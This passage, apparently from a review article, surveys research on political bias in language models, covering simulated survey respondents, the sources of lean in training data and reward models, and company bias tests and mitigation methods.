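Newer simulations have similar faults. In the Pew report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. In the accompanying *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, he reports that "digital twins", simulated counterparts of survey respondents, were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested fast and slow methods of generating samples with GPT-5.4 and found that both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones.

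Some loss of variety comes from predicting each person's most likely answer, whatever kind of model makes the prediction. Suppose 60 of 100 people with the same background support a policy. The most accurate guess for each of them is "support", but a sample made of those guesses shows 100 per cent support. Liu and Hsu (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, found the same loss of variety in conventional statistical models. They gave three language models some of a Taiwanese respondent's survey answers and had them predict the person's answers to other questions. The models were right 52 per cent of the time, within 6 percentage points of a statistical model trained on other respondents from the same survey. Accuracy ranged from 67 per cent on partisan attitudes to 23 per cent on Taiwan's sovereignty, so accuracy on one political subject is a poor guide to accuracy on another.

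### Groups as outsiders imagine them

A persona can also produce the wrong opinions. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, recruited 3,200 Americans, some to write as members of their own group and others to imitate a group they did not belong to. The researchers compared both sets of written answers with those of four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to see which set the models' answers resembled.

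On political questions, the models' non-binary personas were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 32 of 48 comparisons. The figure was 27 for people with impaired vision and for Generation Z, 26 for women, and 15 for White people. These comparisons overlap because they apply six measures to the same texts. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4's persona with impaired vision began by saying that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues think this happens because online text rarely states who wrote it. A passage that mentions blindness may well be a sighted person's description of blind people.

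All four models also gave less varied answers than people did, a problem the researchers call flattening. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered a question 100 times, their answers typically covered only three of the five points on the scale used to classify them. Raising the temperature did not solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

Wang and colleagues blame the flat answers on the training objective, which rewards models for predicting likely text, but this explanation is incomplete. If 60 per cent of writers continue a sentence one way and 40 per cent another, a model scores best in training by predicting those shares, so ignoring the minority would lower its score. Post-training is a more likely cause, since all four models were assistants and the OLMo models became less representative on OpinionQA after it. Safety training alone can't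 be responsible, because one of the four was post-trained on data without moralising answers and still gave flat answers.

The wording of a persona prompt can reduce stereotyping. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine prompt versions on five models. Each prompt assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or through a mock interview in which the persona states its identity. It signalled that identity with an ordinary description, form-like categories, or only a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

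The models used fewer stereotyped words to describe themselves in character when the prompt used names or an interview format. The largest effect was on which language they wrote in. When an English prompt used an ordinary third-person description, one model wrote 98.8 per cent of its self-descriptions as a Hispanic person in a language other than English, compared with none when the prompt used the interview format.

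On 100 OpinionQA questions, the gains were much smaller. The best model, OLMo 2 7B, gave answers that were an average distance of 0.14 from real groups' answers with direct instructions and 0.12 with interviews that stated the identity. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. Using names instead of stating the identity gave 0.14 in every format, so the wording that reduces stereotypes does not necessarily improve survey answers. The personas varied only in race and gender, so the results may not apply to political personas.

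Two of the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random answers. In 88 per cent of cases, Llama put more than 99.9 per cent of the probability on a single option, although it was good at identifying the majority's answer. It could therefore help a researcher guess which answer most of a group would give, but not how large the minority is.

### Matching every answer and missing the connections

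Even correct percentages on every question do not make a realistic sample. Imagine 100 voters and two policies, higher taxes on the rich and stricter border controls:

| Policies supported | Real voters | Simulated voters |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 25 |
| Higher taxes only | 45 | 25 |
| Stricter borders only | 45 | 25 |
| Neither | 5 | 25 |

Each policy has the support of 50 voters in both samples, so comparing the samples one question at a time would show a perfect match. But a party that relied on the simulation would think 25% of voters wanted both policies, when only 5% did.

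Williams and colleagues looked for this kind of error at the group level. They calculated each group's average answer on each question, then measured, for every pair of questions, whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other. This gave a table of correlations for the real groups and one for each set of simulated groups. Finally, they scored how well each simulated table matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match.

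The table compares phi-3 given persona prompts with OpinionGPT, versions of phi-3 fine-tuned (trained further) on text from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman and AskConservatives.

| Source of answers | Match for pairs of questions | Match for pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Human answers with the connections scrambled | −0.004 | 0.001 |
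| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both methods produced results far closer to scrambled data than to the human data. Noise in the human data cannot explain this, because the two halves of the human sample matched almost perfectly.

On single questions, persona prompts produced less disagreement than the real groups had, while OpinionGPT often produced more. The liberal persona gave the same answer every time on 17 of 193 questions, compared with 6 for OpinionGPT's liberal version.

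Answer order had a large effect on both. Reversing the options changed the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or nearly one step on a five-point scale. The liberal persona's average, for example, fell from 0.48 to 0.26. Williams and colleagues used each order for half the answers, which reduces the effect on their main results.

The study is limited because Phi-3 may be too small to represent current models and answered each question separately, so there were no complete simulated people whose opinions could fit together. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) has since compared the full sets of answers that six models and real Americans gave to the World Values Survey and the 2024 election survey. All six models failed its test of realism for individual respondents, even though simulated samples can look right one question at a time.

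GPT-3's success with the twelfth question need not contradict this. Argyle and colleagues gave the model 11 of a person's real answers, while Williams and colleagues gave phi-3 only a phrase such as "a person that identifies as male", which is hardly enough for a model to reconstruct a set of connected opinions.

### Political positions that models reach and resist

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* used far more personas than any of these studies. Seven models took the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented characters, such as a historian from Ankara or a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Most characters stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant. The smallest Qwen model reached 14 per cent of the possible positions on the chart, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 49 per cent. Five of the seven models covered the authoritarian-left quadrant least. The authoritarian left was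 also the hardest role for the Gemma and Qwen models in the earlier compass experiment.

The researchers then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The table shows the average shift on the test's 20-point axes. Positive numbers mean a shift to the economic right or towards authoritarian answers.

| Model | Right-authoritarian: economic | Right-authoritarian: social | Left-libertarian: economic | Left-libertarian: social |
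|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.42 | 2.66 | 0.68 | −1.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.59 | 1.36 | 2.83 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.52 | 3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.20 | 6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.55 | 6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

All seven models moved in the requested direction when told to be right-authoritarian. They generally moved less when told to be left-libertarian, partly because they already leaned that way. But three of the four small models moved to the economic right under that instruction, which their starting position can't explain. The American sense of "libertarian", a supporter of free markets, may have influenced their answers more than the word "left" did, though the study did not test this.

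A persona can shift a model's political answers even when it doesn't mention politics. Personas connected with business gave more right-wing answers than average, and those connected with history gave more left-wing ones, particularly on whether land and drinking water should be goods for sale. If a pollster adds occupations to make simulated respondents more lifelike, the answers may reflect political stereotypes about those occupations.

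Giving a model example answers can shift its own answers more than assigning it a political label. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. System prompts that assigned a left-wing or right-wing role had little effect on most models, even when the prompts listed positions on nine issues. Sample questions with left-wing or right-wing answers had more effect, and the effect grew with the number of samples.

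But when Bianchi and colleagues reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the answer against freedom, most models shifted in the wrong direction. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included similar questionnaires. Another possible explanation is that the samples changed how readily a model answered "yes", which would look like a political shift in one direction on the original questions and in the opposite direction on the reversed ones.

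The final experiment mixed both kinds of question in six languages. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano adapted as expected in all six. Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English, although it had moved more than 5 points on both axes of the compass when told to be right-authoritarian. How well a model adopts a position therefore depends on the method as well as the position. Some of the movement on the compass may also come from the model agreeing more readily, which raises its authoritarian score.

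### Where simulated respondents are useful

The best-supported use of simulated respondents is piloting surveys. Argyle and colleagues spent $29 simulating a survey in which people list words to describe each party, and they suggest using such trials to compare question wordings before paying for interviews. A misleading result at that stage does little harm, because real respondents will still answer the final questionnaire. Researchers can also use simulations to find answer options they have missed, and they don't need racial or gender personas to do so. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 random personas built from details such as pets and favourite meals, its answers were at least as varied as with racial or gender personas.

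A survey planned using simulated answers can be far too small. The number of respondents needed depends on the square of the ratio of the spread of answers to the size of the effect. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans they would need to detect a change since 2012 in the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. ChatGPT's answers had a spread of 16.1 and an effect of 12.5, which implied a sample of 33. The human answers had a spread of 31.4 and an effect of 7.8, which implies about 300.

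Simulations can sometimes rank things well even when they misjudge individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes 57 surveys on personal-care products in which simulated shoppers reproduced people's ranking of the products with about 90 per cent of the reliability that people show when asked twice. Political rankings are less dependable. In a European survey in the same paper, naming the country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, with large differences between questions.

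The evidence does not support replacing opinion polls with simulated responses. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts for 14 races and found a typical error in the winning margin of 8.3 points for simulated data and 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight has a commercial interest in this result because it sells surveys of real people, and an average of several polls is harder to beat than a single poll. Election forecasts can be checked against the results, but there may be no such check for the simulated opinions of a small or rarely surveyed group. Lutz and colleagues advise against replacing human respondents even with the persona wordings that worked best.

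## Training: where the lean comes from and how developers try to reduce it

A model's default political stance comes from training, although a persona or a loaded phrase changes its answers for one conversation. A lean could enter through the text a base model learns from, the example answers developers train it on afterwards, or the ratings used to reward some answers over others. Comparing a finished assistant's answers with poll results can't show which of these sources produced the lean, so researchers have changed one training stage at a time or examined the training material.

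### Adding partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran the most direct experiment. They further trained separate copies of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each on one of six collections of text. Three collections came from news outlets (left-wing, centrist and right-wing) and three from Reddit forums (left-wing, non-political and right-wing). The collections were about the same size, and the researchers had filtered them for hate speech.

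They gave each copy the Political Compass Test. RoBERTa fills in blanks, so they followed each proposition with "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a response, which another model classified.

The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social axis and 0.90 on the economic one, and news text moved it by 0.64 and 0.61. Two random sets of answers to this test typically differ by more than one point on the social axis and two on the economic one, so the size of most shifts means little. Their direction is better evidence, because left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text moved them right. Training RoBERTa for longer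 or on more partisan text did not push it to the extremes.

The added text also affected hate speech detection, a task that does not involve giving an opinion. When the researchers trained the copies of RoBERTa for this task, the left-wing Reddit version scored 89.8 on messages about Black people and the right-wing version scored 88.0. On messages about white people, the left-wing version scored 85.1 and the right-wing version 86.9.

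The experiment shows that training on text alone can change a model's political answers, without anyone rating those answers. It leaves open whether text gave ChatGPT or Claude their lean, because the developers of those models did not end their training with a collection of text chosen for its politics.

### What the training text contains

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines the training text itself. It covers three model families whose developers had published their training data and whose datasets did not overlap. Two language models labelled a sample of documents from each dataset as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with everything non-political counted as neutral. The samples left out collections of code and mathematics.

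| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 base model | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 base model, later stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 base model | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia base model | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3 post-training, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3 post-training, preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

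Every dataset had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The post-training data contained less political content than the text used to train the base models, but that content was more one-sided.

These ratios depend on how accurately the models labelled the documents. In a test on news articles, the models correctly identified 75 per cent of right-leaning articles but only 59 per cent of left-leaning ones, so the true ratios could be higher. They also labelled 14 per cent of neutral articles as partisan. That error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, most of which have nothing to do with politics. But only about one document in twenty was labelled partisan, so even a low error rate could account for many of them. The researchers therefore also counted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet, which requires no labelling of the text, and found the same imbalance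 in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

They then compared the documents' stances with the models' on eight policy areas, such as migration and the welfare state. For the documents, they used

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. If 60 support it and 40 oppose it, the stance is 0.2. For the models, they used the 239 European policy statements from Ceron's earlier work and collected 2,160 answers to each.

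The models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.91 to 0.92 in the base model and rose to 0.96 after training on example answers. For Pythia, which gave many unusable answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Stances on law and order were the weakest of any policy area, both in the data and in the models' answers.

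Each of these correlations rests on only eight policy areas. The four base-model datasets were also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model's stances would probably match text it had never seen nearly as well as its own training data. The study therefore can't show that any model learned its stances from its own data, and Ceron and colleagues don't claim that it does. But the results do count against two other explanations. OLMo's lean did not originate in post-training, because the base model's answers already leaned the same way, though less firmly. And a single slanted dataset can't explain the lean in every model, because the three model families had no datasets in common.

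### Before and after post-training

OpinionQA suggested that post-training could move a model's opinions towards those of liberals, but its clearest cases involved OpenAI models with different base models. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison between Llama 3.1 8B and its post-trained version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave both models 12 established scales of political and social attitudes. On average, the post-trained version was more liberal by 11 per cent of the scale's range.

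Most of that average comes from two scales. The models differed by 95 per cent of the range on a measure of sexism and by 43 per cent on one of right-wing authoritarianism. Without the sexism scale, the average difference falls to about 3 per cent. With both scales removed, the post-trained version is about 1 per cent more conservative. It was more conservative on four of the 12 scales, including party identification.

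On the sexism questionnaire, the base model strongly agreed with every statement, including one that women seek power by getting control over men, and the post-trained version disagreed with every one. The base model would also have given its answers if it tended to agree with whatever it read. In that case, post-training would have changed how the model answers questionnaires as well as, or instead of, its stance on women.

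Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chatbots to estimate how they would have answered without post-training. The estimates implied the same 11 per cent shift, but this is weak confirmation because, as the researchers acknowledge, models contain no record of how each stage of training changed them.

### Does training for truth make a model lean left?

A common defence of left-leaning answers is that they are a by-product of accuracy. If the facts favour one side more often, training a model to be truthful should move it towards that side. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tests this with reward models. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores in post-training to make an assistant more likely to write high-scoring ones. A political preference in the reward model could therefore pass to the assistant.

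The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human ratings, all gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average. People may rate answers highly for many reasons, so the researchers also trained their own reward models only to score true statements above false ones.

The researchers trained reward models from base models of three sizes, using four sets of true and false statements that covered science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. One pair consisted of the true statement that the ozone layer protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation and the false statement that it protects the Earth from pollution. The researchers removed the little political content they found. Even so, in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward models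 scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones. The gap was usually wider in larger models.

The breakdown by topic fits the accuracy defence poorly, even though this result looks like good evidence for it. Each gap in score below is the paper's overall estimate plus its estimate for that topic. A negative gap means left-wing statements scored better.

| Topic | Gap in score |
|---|---|
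| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The reward models' lean was more than three times as strong on labour unions as on climate change. If knowing more facts produced the lean, it should be strongest on climate change, where the scientific evidence clearly favours one side of a factual dispute. On the death penalty, the reward models scored the right-wing statements higher, so training for truth can't explain why chatbots usually argue against executions.

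Many of the statements are neither true nor false. The statements in one pair differ on whether the law should require paid family leave or leave it to employers. Evidence about the effects of leave is relevant, but the choice also depends on how much weight to give parents' needs and employers' freedom. Other statements are partly factual. Researchers can study whether a universal basic income discourages work, but their findings would not settle whether the income is worth paying for. In some pairs, both statements could be true. For example, investment in clean energy may create jobs while some subsidies waste money.

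The reward models may have learned to score wording rather than truth. False statements in the Wikipedia set often contain sweeping or negative wording, such as the claim that Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports. If right-wing statements more often reject or limit something, a model that penalises such wording would score them lower. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that used only runs of up to three words. Its preferences resembled the reward models' on the everyday facts but not on the other three sets. Crude differences in wording are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result, though such a classifier would miss subtler differences in style.

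GPT-3.5 may also have written better statements for the left than for the right. Another model rated the left-wing statements as 81 per cent likely to be liberal, on average, but the right-wing ones as only 65 per cent likely to be conservative. One right-wing statement says that people should rely on private vehicles and that investment in public transport should be minimised, which is more extreme than what many conservatives would say.

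Accuracy can therefore explain a model's answer on the cause of global warming, but not its stance on labor unions or same-sex marriage. Neuman and colleagues point to values instead. All seven chatbots they tested ranked care first and fairness second among five moral principles, ahead of loyalty, authority and purity, which conservatives tend to value more than liberals do. The researchers argue that "bias" is the wrong word for this difference in priorities because it suggests prejudice or distorted thinking.

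They also compare models to people behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, who choose principles of justice without knowing their own race, class or sex. This comparison is less convincing because, although a model has no income or sex of its own, the writers, raters and developers who shaped its priorities do.

### OpenAI's definition and test

Training data may be one source of the lean. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what the data contains, but they do not recommend balancing it with equal amounts of every view, since that could require material that defends Nazism. Brookings suggests recruiting people from a wider range of political and geographic backgrounds to rate answers. The best-known efforts by the companies start by measuring the finished model's answers.

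In October 2025, OpenAI defined political bias as five kinds of behaviour:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue when the user did not ask for only one
- refusing a political question without a good reason

The second item makes ideological mimicry a form of bias in its own right, whichever side the user is on.

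The test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. For each topic, one question is neutral, one leans mildly left, one leans mildly right, and two are emotionally charged, one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question asks how the border affects security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged left-wing question asks why the country is funding "racist border militarization" while children die, and the charged right-wing question asks why the military isn't stopping an invasion. GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

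The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, especially left-wing ones. That difference could come from the models or from the questions, because the left-wing and right-wing versions share a topic but are not exact opposites.

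The score combines five faults without recording which side they favour, so two models with opposite slants could score the same, and a low score does not mean that a model is in the political centre. OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01 per cent of real responses show bias is even harder to interpret, because it covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, fewer than 1 per cent of political answers would be biased, but if only one in 1,000 did, the share could be almost 10 per cent.

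### Anthropic's paired prompts

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described a test that compares answers to matched requests from opposite political sides. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of a request to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, paired with a request to argue that the law weakens it.

Suppose a model answers the first prompt in a pair with three detailed paragraphs and the second with a few bullet points. A grading model would give the pair a low score for even-handedness, the main measure. A pair of equally detailed answers would score well, even if neither mentioned the other side. Two other measures record whether the model acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses to answer.

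The test therefore measures whether a model helps users on both sides equally well. It reveals little about what the model would write about the Affordable Care Act if the user didn't ask it to take a side, which *IssueBench* measures as a default stance.

Anthropic tested models for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 per cent of its answers, and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 per cent. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok to 9 per cent for Llama.

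Claude was tested with its usual system prompt, which told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic also trains Claude to express certain character traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. Since the test measures roughly what Anthropic trains for, Claude's high scores are evidence that the training worked, but not that Anthropic chose the right goal.

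Claude's role as grader seems to be a smaller problem. In a check of even-handedness, Claude agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. In some of the disagreements described in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude marked a pair as uneven, apparently because it gave more weight to whether the two answers were similar in substance and quality. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so the check does not replace ratings by people from both parties.

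In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the models generally performed much like their predecessors on prompts about bias and integrity.

Each company chose its own definition, prompts and grader, and the rankings depend on these choices. GPT-5 had the least bias of the models in OpenAI's test but came fifth of six in Anthropic's. Grok 4 came second in Anthropic's test, although Hall's raters had found Grok the most left-leaning model that summer. Brookings criticises both companies for a lack of transparency and calls for a shared standard that outsiders can check. This criticism applies more to OpenAI, because Anthropic has released its prompts and grading instructions.

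### Training for consistency

A model can help both sides and still treat them differently. The main example in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a request to attack a religion. GPT-5.5 declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and instead offered criticism of particular laws, movements and interpretations, but it criticised Christianity itself under ten headings, from colonialism to hypocrisy. Neither answer takes a position on an election issue, and a user who saw only one might not notice anything odd.

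The researchers built 50 such pairs, including socialism and capitalism, and Obama and Reagan. A judging model compares the two answers for 38 techniques, such as selective quotation and caveats that appear on only one side, to produce a score for "sentiment consistency". Despite its name, a second score, "helpfulness consistency", averages how helpful each answer is. The researchers include it because a model can easily sound balanced by hedging everything. A model that refused both sides would be perfectly consistent but would score badly on helpfulness.

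They then trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. For roughly half, the reward depended only on how helpful the answer was. For the rest, it was

reward = balance × helpfulness

Another model judged balance by comparing the answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on the same topic, and gave the highest score to answers midway between them. The formula multiplied this score by one for helpfulness, so a perfectly balanced but unhelpful answer received no reward.

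The table shows the results, with scores on Anthropic's pairs in the last column. GPT-5.5 did the judging.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
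| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The first two columns favor the trained model, because it was the only one trained for the qualities they measure. The last column is a better test, since its prompts were quite different from those used in training. The measures also overlap little. Before training, for example, Qwen scored as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro on even-handedness but much worse on sentiment consistency.

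Grok 4.3 scored 53 per cent, far below the 96 per cent that Anthropic reported for Grok 4. The grader and possibly the settings had also changed, so the drop does not prove that Grok became less even-handed. But the other companies' models still scored around 90 per cent or a little lower under the new grader, so the grader alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

Symmetry is a questionable goal for some pairs. Obama and Reagan had different records, and an accurate account of each need not contain equal praise and blame. The training method also treats the midpoint between two machine-written answers as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if one answer is more extreme than the other, the midpoint shifts toward it. Balanced rhetoric also differs from public consensus, so they suggest that developers might instead aim for the policy preferences of a representative citizens' assembly.

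A system prompt takes far fewer resources, but it seems to work less well. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness fell by about as much.

### Learning from slanted feedback

Consistency training needs a judge that can recognise balance. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that all the available feedback is slanted, and proposes telling the model about the slant. Each training prompt describes the editor whose preferences the answer reflects, such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative". After training, the prompt describes an unbiased editor, which the model never saw in training. If the model has learned how answers vary with the editor, it may be able to work out what an unbiased editor would want.

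The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on articles written from four partisan viewpoints, with no balanced examples, and tested it on Anthropic's pairs:

| Training | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| Slanted articles, no labels | 49.8% |
| Slanted articles, labels in random order | 49.4% |
| Slanted articles, correct labels | 64.8% |

The randomly labelled version shows that extra words in the prompt were not enough to produce the improvement. Correct labels recovered almost half of the 32 points lost to slanted training. The original model, which had no slanted training, still did best, although it refused more often. The method can therefore limit the damage from slanted data, but it is not yet a way to improve an ordinary assistant.

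It would also be harder to apply outside the laboratory, because a developer would have to identify the slant of each rater or document. The researchers knew the slant of every article because they had requested it. Closely related Claude models produced both the articles and the grades, and they may have favoured one another's style, so Harris and colleagues treat the results as an indication of direction only.

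### Rules for models the government buys

Developers also face political demands about what a balanced model should be. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that seeks to limit federal purchases to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". According to Brookings, the order defines ideological bias broadly, including concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. In October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how companies could comply.

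The order's two requirements can conflict. Suppose an official asks a model whether employers discriminate by race. A truthful answer would have to describe the research on hiring. If that research found evidence of discrimination, a critic could say the answer promoted one of the ideas the order treats as ideological. The examples Brookings lists are all ideas associated with the left, so a test based on them would miss a slant to the right.

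Brookings fears that companies will make their models more conservative to please the administration and call the result neutral. The order applies only to government purchases, but a company that sells the same model to all its customers might change it for the others too. But when Brookings tested models, it found such a shift only in Grok.

A model's owner can change its answers within a day. In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead. Because the change followed Musk's complaint, it is not evidence that the order had any effect.

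Overcorrection would be difficult to detect from the direction of change alone. Most models start left of centre on most tests, so a correction to the centre and a push past it to the right would look the same at first. Paired requests from left-wing and right-wing users could help distinguish them, because a model that had moved too far would begin to give the left-wing users weaker answers.
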